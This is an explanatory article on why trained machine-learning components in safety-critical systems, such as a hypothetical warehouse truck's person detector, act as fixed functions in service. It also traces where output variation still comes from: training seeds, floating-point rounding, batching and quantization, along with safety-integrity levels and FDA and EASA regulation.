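# Probabilistic machine-learning components in safety-critical systems: why they behave as fixed functions in service and where random error comes from

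## What makes a machine-learning component probabilistic?

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure can injure people, damage the environment or cause some other catastrophe. Examples include anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines, train control systems and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. No such system is perfectly safe. The report defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and by its definition of safety, engineers consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level can be very low. The report cites airline industry figures for 2022 that put the fatality risk on commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would expect to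 wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident.

Some safety-critical systems now contain a machine-learning component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data instead of from written rules. Engineers call the parameters weights and use the word inference for running the trained model on a new input. In most safety-critical products, the component gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Much of the writing on such components nevertheless describes them as probabilistic or stochastic, which a newcomer may take to mean that the output varies randomly even when the input stays the same. People keep using the word "probabilistic" because it has several other, legitimate meanings.

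### A person detector on a warehouse truck

This example uses a hypothetical driverless truck with illustrative figures. The truck weighs two tonnes with its load and moves pallets at up to 1.5 metres per second through a warehouse where people also work on foot. A camera on its front takes ten images a second. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that depend on its weights, processes each image. It draws a box around every region it classifies as a person and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. When a box in the truck's path scores 0.5 or more, ordinary software applies the brakes. A miss occurs when a person is in the truck's path but no such box appears there, and a false alarm is a box where nobody is standing.

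Real vehicles of this kind are often heavier and faster. According to *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), most automated guided vehicles in industry carry one to eight tons at top speeds of two to three metres per second, usually in traffic that includes pedestrians. The international standard ISO 3691-4 governs their safety. According to the safety-equipment maker Pilz in *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), it sets required performance levels (machinery's grades of reliability) for the trucks' safety functions, including the detection of people. Cameras with learned detectors have also been used on warehouse robots, at least in research. The system in *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) uses a neural network to find people in ordinary colour video, estimates their 3D positions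 and infers from head direction whether each person is aware of the robot.

### Training examples in place of a specification

Engineers normally start from a written specification. A typical specification is that a certain valve should open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent the vessel from rupturing. The International Electrotechnical Commission uses this example to illustrate a safety function (IEC, 2022). A programmer can turn the specification into code, and a tester can check the code against it.

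Nobody can write the corresponding sentence for a person in an image, because people crouch, carry boxes that hide their faces, and stand half behind racks. The pixels of a person in a dark coat against a dark shelf may be more like those of the empty shelf than those of a person in a yellow vest. The National Academies make the same point about cars, and conclude that a learned component's training examples are its specification. The truck's makers would collect warehouse images, have annotators draw a box around each person, and let a training algorithm adjust the network's weights until its boxes match the annotators' as closely as possible. A formula called the loss function measures the remaining mismatch.

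This method makes it possible to build detectors that nobody could program by hand, but it has drawbacks that a written rule does not. The training examples can never cover every input, so engineers rely on a kind of smoothness, the assumption that an image "between" two training images should get a response between the two correct ones. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates this with a curve fitted to eleven slightly inaccurate points from a parabola. The fitted curve stays near the parabola where the points are close together but strays from it in the wide gap between two distant points. Its output does not show where this happens. A neural network is far more flexible than this curve, so it can stray further.

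Errors also have other sources. Annotators omit or misplace boxes. Training favours common cases over rare ones because common cases contribute more to the average loss. An algorithm may also learn an accidental regularity. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. On the truck, the equivalent might be a detector that has learned the reflective vest instead of the person wearing it. That detector would do very well in a test where everybody wore a vest.

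Engineers cannot find any of these defects by reading the weights. Formal proof does not scale to networks of this size, so verification has to rely on testing, which produces error rates. A warehouse is an easier case than a public road because its operational domain (the conditions the system is designed for) is narrower and more predictable, but verification there still has to rely on testing.

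### Four meanings of "probabilistic"

People who call the truck's detector probabilistic may be thinking of how it was made. The training images are a sample from all the scenes that warehouses could produce, and another week of photography would have produced a different sample. The training procedure also uses random numbers, typically to set the initial weights and shuffle the images. Some variation does not even follow a known probability law. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reserves "stochastic" for processes that probability theory can describe, and notes that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, runs training code in ways that are optimised for speed and add variation that is harder to analyse. Two training runs on the same images can therefore produce detectors that make different mistakes.

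The randomness in training ends before the truck leaves the factory. Training again may produce a slightly different detector, but each trained detector stays fixed in service. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines random errors as differences between repeated measurements of the same quantity. It describes all machine-learning models as stochastic by nature and infers that random errors affect them. This inference holds if "repeated" means that the engineers train again, but not if it means that one trained detector processes the same image again, because the random numbers used in training play no further part.

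A different reason for the word lies in the form of the output. Classifiers return scores that users can read as probabilities. In the notation of Stadelmann and colleagues, the trained model implements

f(x) = p(y | x),

where x is the input (for the truck, all the pixel values of one image), y is the outcome (person or no person), and p(y | x) is the probability of that outcome given the input. They call the model a "probabilistic function" for this reason. But a function whose values are probabilities can be as fixed as any other. A life insurer's mortality table lists a probability of death for each age, and a clerk who looks up the age of 70 twice finds the same number twice. If the detector returns 0.93 for a certain image, it will return 0.93 for that image tomorrow, and the truck will brake both times. Whether about 93 percent of the boxes with that score really contain a person is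 a question about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The same paper also explains that engineers fix the parameters before deployment and that nearly all deployed systems learn nothing afterwards. The two statements are compatible once "probabilistic" refers to the meaning of the score.

Probability comes in again when testers measure how well the detector performs. If it misses 200 of 10,000 images that each contain a person (illustrative figures), its miss rate is 2 percent. That rate depends on both the detector and the collection of images. The result for each image is fixed, so repeating the test under the same conditions will produce the same 200 misses. The 2 percent is a chance only for someone who does not know which image comes next and expects it to come from a similar mix.

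An error rate can nonetheless lead people to treat each use of a model as an independent random trial. Stadelmann and colleagues discuss a visual inspection model that is right on 95 percent of images, in a factory where one item may need 30 images. They calculate the chance of at least one error per item as 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. This calculation is correct if errors on the 30 images are independent, but independence does not follow from the 95 percent accuracy alone.

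Finally, some models make a random draw while they run. When a language model writes text, the network usually calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a separate routine then picks a word at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same question may therefore get different answers. This variation in output for an identical input is called run-time randomness. If the truck's detector included such a draw, the truck might stop for a person in one run and drive on in another, even with identical images.

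A fielded component is random only if it uses randomness at run time. A detector can be trained on a sample of images, output a score between 0 and 1 and have a measured miss rate, and still be deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever the same input and internal state recur. The detector on the truck calculates a probability but does not draw a random outcome from it.

### Faults, failures and their causes

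Safety engineers had terms for chance long before machine-learning components came into use. Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, quote the main ones from international standards. A failure is an event in which an item loses the ability to perform a required function. A fault is the state of being unable to perform that function, which lasts until somebody removes the cause. Both definitions depend on what the item is required to do. A shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds fails if it takes longer, even if it eventually closes.

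The truck's protective system is required to stop the truck before it reaches a person. When the system brakes for a shadow, the warehouse loses a few seconds of work, and the standards class this as a safe failure. Missing a person can be a dangerous failure, which is one that prevents the required function from operating when it is needed.

The standards also divide failures by cause. A random failure results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. For example, the camera's power supply may last two years or twelve, but records of many such supplies yield a failure rate. A systematic failure, in the definition that Lundteigen and Rausand quote from the standard IEC 61508, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. If a programmer entered the wrong braking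 distance for loads above one tonne, the truck would overshoot on every stop with a heavy load and never with a light one. Replacing a worn-out power supply with an identical part solves the problem, but replacing the controller would not stop the truck from overshooting, because the spare contains the same mistake.

Systematic causes can account for many failures. The IEC overview summarises a study by the British workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44 percent of them, in design and implementation in 15 percent, and in installation and commissioning in 6 percent, so in roughly two-thirds of the incidents it was present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small (44 percent is 15 incidents), but the result is a reason for concern about components specified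 only by the images their makers were able to collect. Researchers disagree about whether a detector's misses count as random or systematic. The 2021 white paper treats them as partly random, while *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a learned sign detector as deterministic and systematic but still models its misses as random failures.

### How safety engineers state a failure rate

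IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, measures dangerous failure in two ways, depending on how often the safety function has to act. Lundteigen and Rausand explain why in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. A fire-protection system may stand idle for years and can be broken for months without harm, so engineers use the average probability that it is in a failed state when a fire comes, called the probability of failure on demand. Where demands come more than once a year, or continuously, there is little time to find a fault before it does damage, so engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. Safety functions on machinery usually fall into this second group. The truck's does too, because people step into its path many times in a shift.

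For each measure the standard has four bands, the safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. The certification company Intertek (2026) reproduces the limits from the 2010 edition:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand (one demand a year or fewer) | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
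| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

(An older guidance page from HSE has 10⁻⁶ as the lower limit for functions in low demand; the standard's own limit is 10⁻⁵.)

The two columns have different units, so their numbers cannot be compared directly. A low-demand function reduces risk by a factor equal to the reciprocal of its probability of failure. The IEC overview has an example in which a fatal accident would happen about once in ten years without protection. A function that fails on one demand in 80, which is within level 1, would reduce that to about once in 800 years. In the hourly column, level 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running for a single truck. A fleet of 1,000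 trucks running around the clock would accumulate a million hours in six weeks.

A safety integrity level applies to a complete safety function. For the truck, that function includes the camera, the network, the controller and the brakes, so the network may account for only part of the permitted rate. Current standards give little help in deciding how large that part should be. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that they set no probabilistic targets for software because software fails systematically. Developers must instead follow prescribed methods for avoiding and removing mistakes. The detector is also software, but it has no written specification, so its developers cannot apply many of these methods, and the evidence they do have is a measured error rate. Such rates tend to be high compared with those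 in the table. The National Academies contrast the 5 percent error considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the one in a billion expected of critical subsystems.

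## Why does a trained model behave as a fixed function once it is fielded?

The makers of the warehouse truck could train its detector ten times on the same images and get ten different networks, but the truck carries only one of them.

### From random starting weights to a released file

At the start of training, the software fills the network with small random weights. The weights must differ because units that start out identical would receive identical corrections and never learn to respond to different things. The software then shuffles the training images and takes a small batch, for example 50 out of 50,000 (illustrative figures, like all the truck's figures). It runs the network on the batch, measures the mismatch with the annotators' boxes, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that mismatch. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction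 that lowers the mismatch and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the images takes 1,000 of these corrections, and training may take a hundred passes, with a new shuffle each time. Engineers often add more randomness, for example by mirroring or darkening some images at random, or by switching off a random selection of units during each correction, a technique called dropout that they normally disable once training is over.

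The order of the corrections matters because each one starts from the weights the previous one left. If an early batch contains mostly people in yellow vests, the network moves towards responding to vests, and later batches adjust a network that already has that tendency. Two runs with different starting weights or different shuffles therefore usually end with different weights.

The random numbers used in training come from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. An algorithm that uses such numbers may still be deterministic, according to the entry *deterministic algorithm* in the Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures. In principle, the truck's makers could repeat a training run exactly by reusing the seed, although hardware effects can prevent this. Training is random in the sense that nobody has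 a reason to prefer seed 17 to seed 18, even though the choice affects which detector results.

Training ends when the engineers stop correcting the network, choose a version of it and save its weights to a file. Each truck receives a copy of that file. Similarly, the manufacturer of a combination lock may have picked the numbers at random, but the lock opens to the same numbers every day.

The released detector will differ from the ideal one for reasons that predate its release. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), the white paper that describes all learned models as stochastic, divides this gap into three parts. The approximation error arises because the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the ideal function. The estimation error arises because the training images are only a sample, and the optimisation error arises because the training algorithm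 may stop at weights that are good but not the best available. Collecting more images would change the estimation error, and training with another seed would change the optimisation error. Once the weights are saved, however, all three errors are properties of one function, and running it again does not change them.

### One inference by hand

The arithmetic of a single unit shows what happens on the truck. Suppose that a unit receives two numbers for some region of the image. The first is 0.8 and measures how much the region resembles an upright human outline. The second is 0.3 and measures how much it resembles part of a rack. (Inputs inside a real network rarely have such clear meanings.) Training has left the unit with a weight of 2 for the outline, a weight of −1 for the rack, and an offset of −0.5. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the offset:

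z = 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8

The logistic function then converts this sum, which could be any number, into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69

The score is above the threshold of 0.5, so the output is "person" and the truck brakes.

No step in this calculation is random. The software compares the 0.69 with 0.5 and gets the same result every time; it does not use the 0.69 as the probability in a random draw. A full detector contains a very large number of such units, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next, but the longer chain does not introduce chance.

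Some detectors also carry information from one image to the next, for instance to follow a person who walks behind a pillar. Such a detector may return different boxes for two identical images because different images came before them. It is still deterministic under the definition in the Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures, where "the input" to an algorithm with internal state means everything it has received since it started from its initial state. If engineers restart the detector and feed it the same sequence of images, it returns the same boxes.

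### What follows for testing

Suppose the truck fails to brake for a worker crouching beside a rack. If the truck recorded the image, along with the preceding ones if the detector has internal state, engineers can run the same weights on the recording and reproduce the miss, which is one reason to keep records. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes data recording in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, both for monitoring safety in operation and for investigating incidents and accidents.

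The engineers can also edit the recorded image. They might lighten the worker's coat, remove the rack or move the worker half a metre, and check after each edit whether a box appears. Because the function is fixed, any change in the output must come from the edit. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such comparisons contrastive evaluations. They compare the outputs for a base input and modified versions of it to check for changes that should not occur. If the truck's detector made random draws, the engineers would have to run each version many times to separate the effect of the edit from chance.

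A pass is as repeatable as a miss, but it is certain only for the exact input that the engineers tested. The single unit above is simple enough for a tester to work out its behaviour on nearby inputs too. With the rack value at 0.3, the output stays "person" until the outline value falls to 0.4. But suppose the network also contains a second unit, which calculates 100 times the outline value minus 81 and passes the result to the first unit only if it is positive. The first unit subtracts that result from its own sum. At an outline value of 0.8, the second unit calculates −1 and passes on nothing, so the score is still 0.69. At 0.82 it passes on 1. The sum becomes 0.84 − 1 = −0.16, the score drops to 0.46, and the network misses the person, a failure that a test at 0.8 alone would not reveal.

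Here a tester could find the problem by reading the weights. In a real detector, this is not possible because the effects of many units overlap. Testers cannot try all the inputs either. The number of possible grey images of just 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 values for each pixel, has about 740,000 digits.

Testers also cannot rely on a common check from conventional software, which is to measure how much of the code their tests execute. Under a rule such as "if the load is above one tonne, brake earlier", loads of 1.2 and 1.3 tonnes follow the same path through the program, so a tester can see that the program treats them alike. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing a single image can execute nearly all of its code without showing how the network will handle the next one.

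Engineers therefore treat determinism and robustness as separate properties. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis carried out with the Italian helicopter maker Leonardo, defines robustness partly as giving "an equivalent response within the neighbourhood of an input". The two-unit network above is deterministic, but it is not robust near 0.8.

### Different detectors from one recipe

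A recipe is everything the makers decide before a training run: the images, the type of network, the loss function and the settings of the training algorithm. The makers usually test the resulting detector on images set aside at random from the same collection. Two detectors can do equally well on that test and still behave differently on other images.

D'Amour and colleagues call a recipe underspecified if it could return many different models that score about the same on the set-aside data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, (3, 7) and (9, 1) both solve x + y = 10, and checking the sum gives no grounds for choosing between them. The recipe behind the detector that learned the reflective vest is underspecified, because where everybody wears a vest, that detector can get the same test score as one that responds to bodies. The recipe does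 not favour either detector, so the seed may decide which one the makers get.

Researchers already knew that a model can learn the wrong thing from misleading training data. In one of the paper's examples, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so one would expect any network trained on them to have the same defect. With underspecification, a good solution scores just as well as a bad one, and training may arrive at either.

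D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in production-grade training recipes for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied arbitrary choices, such as the seed, that left the ordinary test score unchanged. They then ran stress tests on the resulting models, using inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. Some tests compared results between subgroups, and others used data that differed from the training data in a specific way. They found evidence of underspecification in every application. Models that had looked equivalent differed on the stress tests, whereas a single defect shared by all the models would have lowered their scores by a similar amount.

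The study dates from 2020, so the size of the differences it found may not hold for a detector trained today, but its method still applies. The truck's makers could train ten detectors, each with a different seed, and find that each misses between 1.9 and 2.1 percent of the people in the ordinary test images. On a stress set of people in dark coats in front of dark shelves, the same ten might miss between 4 and 15 percent, with an average of 8 percent (again illustrative figures).

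The 8 percent is a reasonable guess at how an eleventh detector would do, but it does not describe the detector on the truck. If the makers released the one that misses 15 percent of such people, every truck in the fleet misses 15 percent of them, even though the other nine detectors did better. The makers could install all ten and average their scores, but the combination would be another fixed function with its own error rate, which they would have to measure.

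Safety evidence therefore has to come from tests of the released weights. When a research paper gives a method's average accuracy over several training runs, the figure describes the training procedure. If the makers retrain a detector on the same images with a new seed, the result is a new component, even if its ordinary test score matches the old one to a decimal place.

### Locked algorithms and algorithms that keep learning

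The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The definition comes from its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, which gives look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers as examples.

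To be locked under FDA's definition, an algorithm must not change with use and must give the same result whenever it receives the same input. A language model with frozen weights does not change with use, but if it picks its words at random, it can give different answers to the same question, so it is not locked. The truck's detector meets both conditions. FDA reported at the time that the learned algorithms it had cleared or approved were typically locked, and that changes beyond the original authorisation would probably need a new review.

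The opposite of a locked algorithm is an adaptive one, which changes its behaviour through a defined learning process after release. The hand-worked unit can show why this complicates testing. Suppose that the input (0.8, 0.3) came from a shadow, that a warehouse supervisor marks the stop as a false alarm, and that the truck is allowed to learn from it. A standard training rule corrects each weight as follows:

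new weight = old weight − step size × (score − label) × input

The label is 0 because nobody was there, and the step size is 0.1. The rule moves the outline weight from 2 to 2 − 0.1 × 0.69 × 0.8 ≈ 1.945, and the rack weight from −1 to about −1.021. The offset's input counts as 1, so it moves from −0.5 to about −0.569. These changes are small, but they apply to every later image, not only to shadows. The second row below is a real person partly hidden by a rack.

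| Input (outline, rack) | Score and output before the correction | Score and output after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3), a shadow | 0.69, "person" | 0.66, "person" |
| (0.5, 0.45), a person behind a rack | 0.51, "person" | 0.49, no person |

The correction does not remove the false alarm that prompted it, and it makes the truck drive on towards a person it would have braked for the day before. Tests of the old weights no longer fully apply. If each truck in the fleet learned from its own stops, the trucks' weights would also diverge, and engineers could replay a failure only with the exact weights the truck had at that moment.

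Adaptive software can nevertheless be useful. FDA mentions tuning an algorithm to a particular hospital's patients or a physician's preferences, and a warehouse that changes its uniforms would benefit similarly. The agency describes adaptation in two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm learns how to change, for example from new cases, and in the update stage, the new version goes into use. An adaptive algorithm can therefore be as fixed as a locked one between updates. The two differ in how often the function changes and who checks it before it does, which is why FDA places products on a spectrum from locked to continuously learning.

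Continuous learning in the field has remained rare, and Stadelmann and colleagues point to unsolved technical problems. In December 2020, FDA began a project with the University of California, San Francisco, *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, to find statistical methods that would let algorithms evolve continuously and safely.

The 2019 paper was never binding. FDA issued it for discussion and stated that it was not draft guidance. The agency has since changed its rules for updating released models, but in August 2026 its glossary of digital health terms still listed "Locked Model" as a term related to adaptive models.

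### Offline training in aviation

Aviation has been more restrictive. In 2020 a project group with members from Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that learn only during development. The group's report (Redman, Ward and Carrico 2020, *AFE 87*) has one development process for models with fixed parameters and another for models updated in service. The white paper by Delseny and colleagues, with contributors from the aviation, rail and car industries, covers only offline learning, which finishes before the system enters service. They call this a reasonable first step towards certification.

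EASA's main document on the subject is a concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024), a form of early guidance that prepares for later rules. Its central idea is learning assurance, which means collecting evidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the resulting component meets its requirements. This in effect presupposes that the learning has ended, since nobody can show that they have corrected the errors of a process that is still running. In the definitions that Dalla Corte adapts from the concept paper, engineers also check the learning process separately from the "inference model", the version that will run on the aircraft. EASA lists the "stochastic origin" of learned models among the reasons why people find their behaviour hard to understand. That phrase places the randomness in the model's origin and leaves open whether the finished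 model has any.

Freezing a model does not make it acceptable for every purpose. Aviation engineers assign each item of software or hardware a development assurance level from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety). Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept components from supervised learning (training on labelled examples, as with the truck's detector) only if they contain no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA set these restrictions because experience with the guidance is limited and some of the methods for showing compliance at the highest levels do not exist yet.

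The agency has since begun to turn this guidance into rules. The work builds on Issue 02, according to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and allowed three months for comments. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to the individual fields of aviation.

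The first notice was still a proposal in September 2026, according to a paper EASA (2026) wrote for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The paper's list of recent EASA documents did not include the second notice. EASA is also revising the concept paper. It published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August.

When it opened the consultation, EASA (2026) explained that the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", where the user may not be present during operation. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, receiving rewards for good results. This learning need not continue in service, because engineers can train the model in a simulator, then stop the training and save the weights, as they do with a detector trained on labelled images. A controller frozen in this way would be as fixed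 in flight as the truck's detector is in the warehouse.

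## When can the same input still give a different output?

Frozen weights determine which calculation a component performs, but the output also depends on the computer that performs it. In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) call a program "nominally deterministic" if its starting state and inputs determine every later state. On a real machine, such a program may still give different results for the same inputs because the processor has a fault, another processor affects the result, or heat and humidity cause intermittent failures. In machine-learning components, variation also comes from rounding, the timing of inputs, and random draws that the designers included deliberately.

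### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, a common format, keeps 53 binary digits. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as 1/3 has in decimal, so the computer stores the nearest value it can. It also rounds after every addition, which makes the order of addition matter:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

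0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.3, and the error remains after the next addition. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 gives exactly 0.5. The two final answers differ by about 10⁻¹⁶.

Rounding loses more when the numbers being added differ greatly in size. With only three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example in double precision. A program added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

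A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) speeds this up by splitting the work among its cores. To add 100 products, five cores might add 20 each and then combine the five partial sums. Software libraries contain several routines, called kernels, for the same multiplication, and choose one based on the chip and the size of the task. Kernels may split the products differently and so round differently.

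The output does not vary randomly as long as the kernel and the split stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. Random variation can arise when cores add their partial sums to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Language models do not need this operation to produce text, but some other models do. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of accelerator chips from different manufacturers, describes an operation that gave three different outputs over 10,000 runs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) found that inference added a noticeable part of the variation in a graph neural network (a model for data in the form of linked points), although training added more.

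### Other people's requests

Users of language models had long noticed that the same question could get different answers even at temperature zero, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) instead of sampling at random. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generated 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times.

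All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A model's choice of each token depends on the tokens it has already produced, so texts that differ in one token can differ more as they continue.

To use a GPU efficiently, a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size affects which kernel runs and how it splits the additions. One user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers, but a single user cannot control what other users send.

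Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the order of addition the same for every batch size. In the attention step, for example, where the model combines information from earlier tokens, its kernel always cuts the work into pieces of a fixed length. A list of 1,000 items becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many requests are waiting. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after one kernel was improved. The count of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not give a general rate. Within the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described building the method into SGLang, a program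 for serving language models.

In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in tests of six image generators. With the prompt and the seed fixed, they generated each image alone and again in a batch, then repeated both runs exactly. Every exact repeat matched to the last bit, but nearly every batched image differed from the one generated alone. For one model, Emu3.5, none of 100 pairs matched, and their average structural similarity was about 0.6, where identical images score 1. Most batched images were different but equally acceptable, though some, such as pictures of digits and counters, were visibly worse. Batching did not affect the output of another model, HiDream-O1, in two number formats but changed it substantially in a third.

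According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the GPUs can also change a language model's answers, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning. One cause is that Nvidia's specialised matrix units round intermediate results differently from one chip generation to the next. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the same chips' general-purpose multiply-and-add instructions follow the arithmetic standard exactly, so they return the same bits on every generation.

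### Rounding on a robot's own computer

The warehouse truck's computer serves no other users and processes one image at a time, so the batch size never changes. The detector's rounding would change if the makers moved it to another computer or updated the software that runs it.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on 1,000 images using four Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers with the type of processor found in phones. With the standard kernels, all four boards returned identical bytes, although they had three different processor designs. When they switched one board to another library of kernels, the output changed on all 1,000 images. On average, about 15 of the 23 binary digits they compared still agreed, and every image kept the same label.

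The remedy they studied is to calculate in integers. Engineers often convert a network's weights and intermediate values to 8-bit integers to make it faster, and integer addition has no rounding, so its order does not matter. The converted classifier gave byte-identical output in every configuration. Two larger networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, also gave byte-identical output for 500 images on two boards. The running total needs enough bits to avoid overflow. A 32-bit total can hold 131,072 products of two 8-bit integers, and ResNet50V2, the larger network, adds at most 2,048 at a time.

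Integer arithmetic can still give different outputs on some older Intel-type processors, because one instruction adds pairs of products into a 16-bit result, which can't exceed 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, so the processor stores 32,767 instead. The kernel determines which products are paired, so it can also affect the output. Converting only the weights to integers doesn't remove the variation either. When Conde and colleagues did this with Emu3.5, leaving the other values in floating point, batching changed its images as much as before.

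Conversion also produces a different function. It changed the chosen label for 40 of the 500 images with MobileNetV2 and for 34 with ResNet50V2, and the changes were the same on both boards. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra work for a company, and their study is a preprint, but the arithmetic behind the result is easy to check. If the truck's makers converted their detector, they would gain repeatability across computers but would have to measure its miss rate again.

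Rounding alone is unlikely to change whether the truck brakes. If the first 15 binary digits of a score agree, two versions of it differ by about one part in 30,000. A score of 0.69 would change in the fifth decimal place, and the truck would brake in both cases. Only a score within about 0.000015 of the 0.5 threshold could cross it. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, one or two boxes in 100,000 would do so. This estimate is illustrative, since real scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) similarly notes that, for medical images, a numerical difference is harmless when the leading answer is far ahead and becomes visible when it changes which answer leads.

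The logistic function explains part of this. When a small change δ enters the sum z, the score s changes by about s(1 − s)δ, which is about 0.25δ at a score of 0.5 and 0.01δ at 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models, where rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Removing duplicate detections can also make an object detector's output vary between machines. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for one person, and a clean-up routine sorts the boxes by score and deletes those that overlap a higher-scoring one. When two boxes have nearly equal scores, a CPU and a GPU may sort them differently and keep different boxes. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) traced disagreements between machines to this step and removed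 them by breaking ties with the boxes' coordinates.

Unnoticed settings may be more dangerous in practice than rounding. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), inference repeated bit for bit, but a setting left over from earlier speed measurements made the detectors run on the test images in a different arithmetic format from the one used for training and validation. In some of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's runs, the software accepted a request for one kernel library without an error and used another. *Scalpel* (2025) also found inconsistent outputs in the frameworks that run networks in cars, and attributes them to mismatched implementations, precision errors and randomness.

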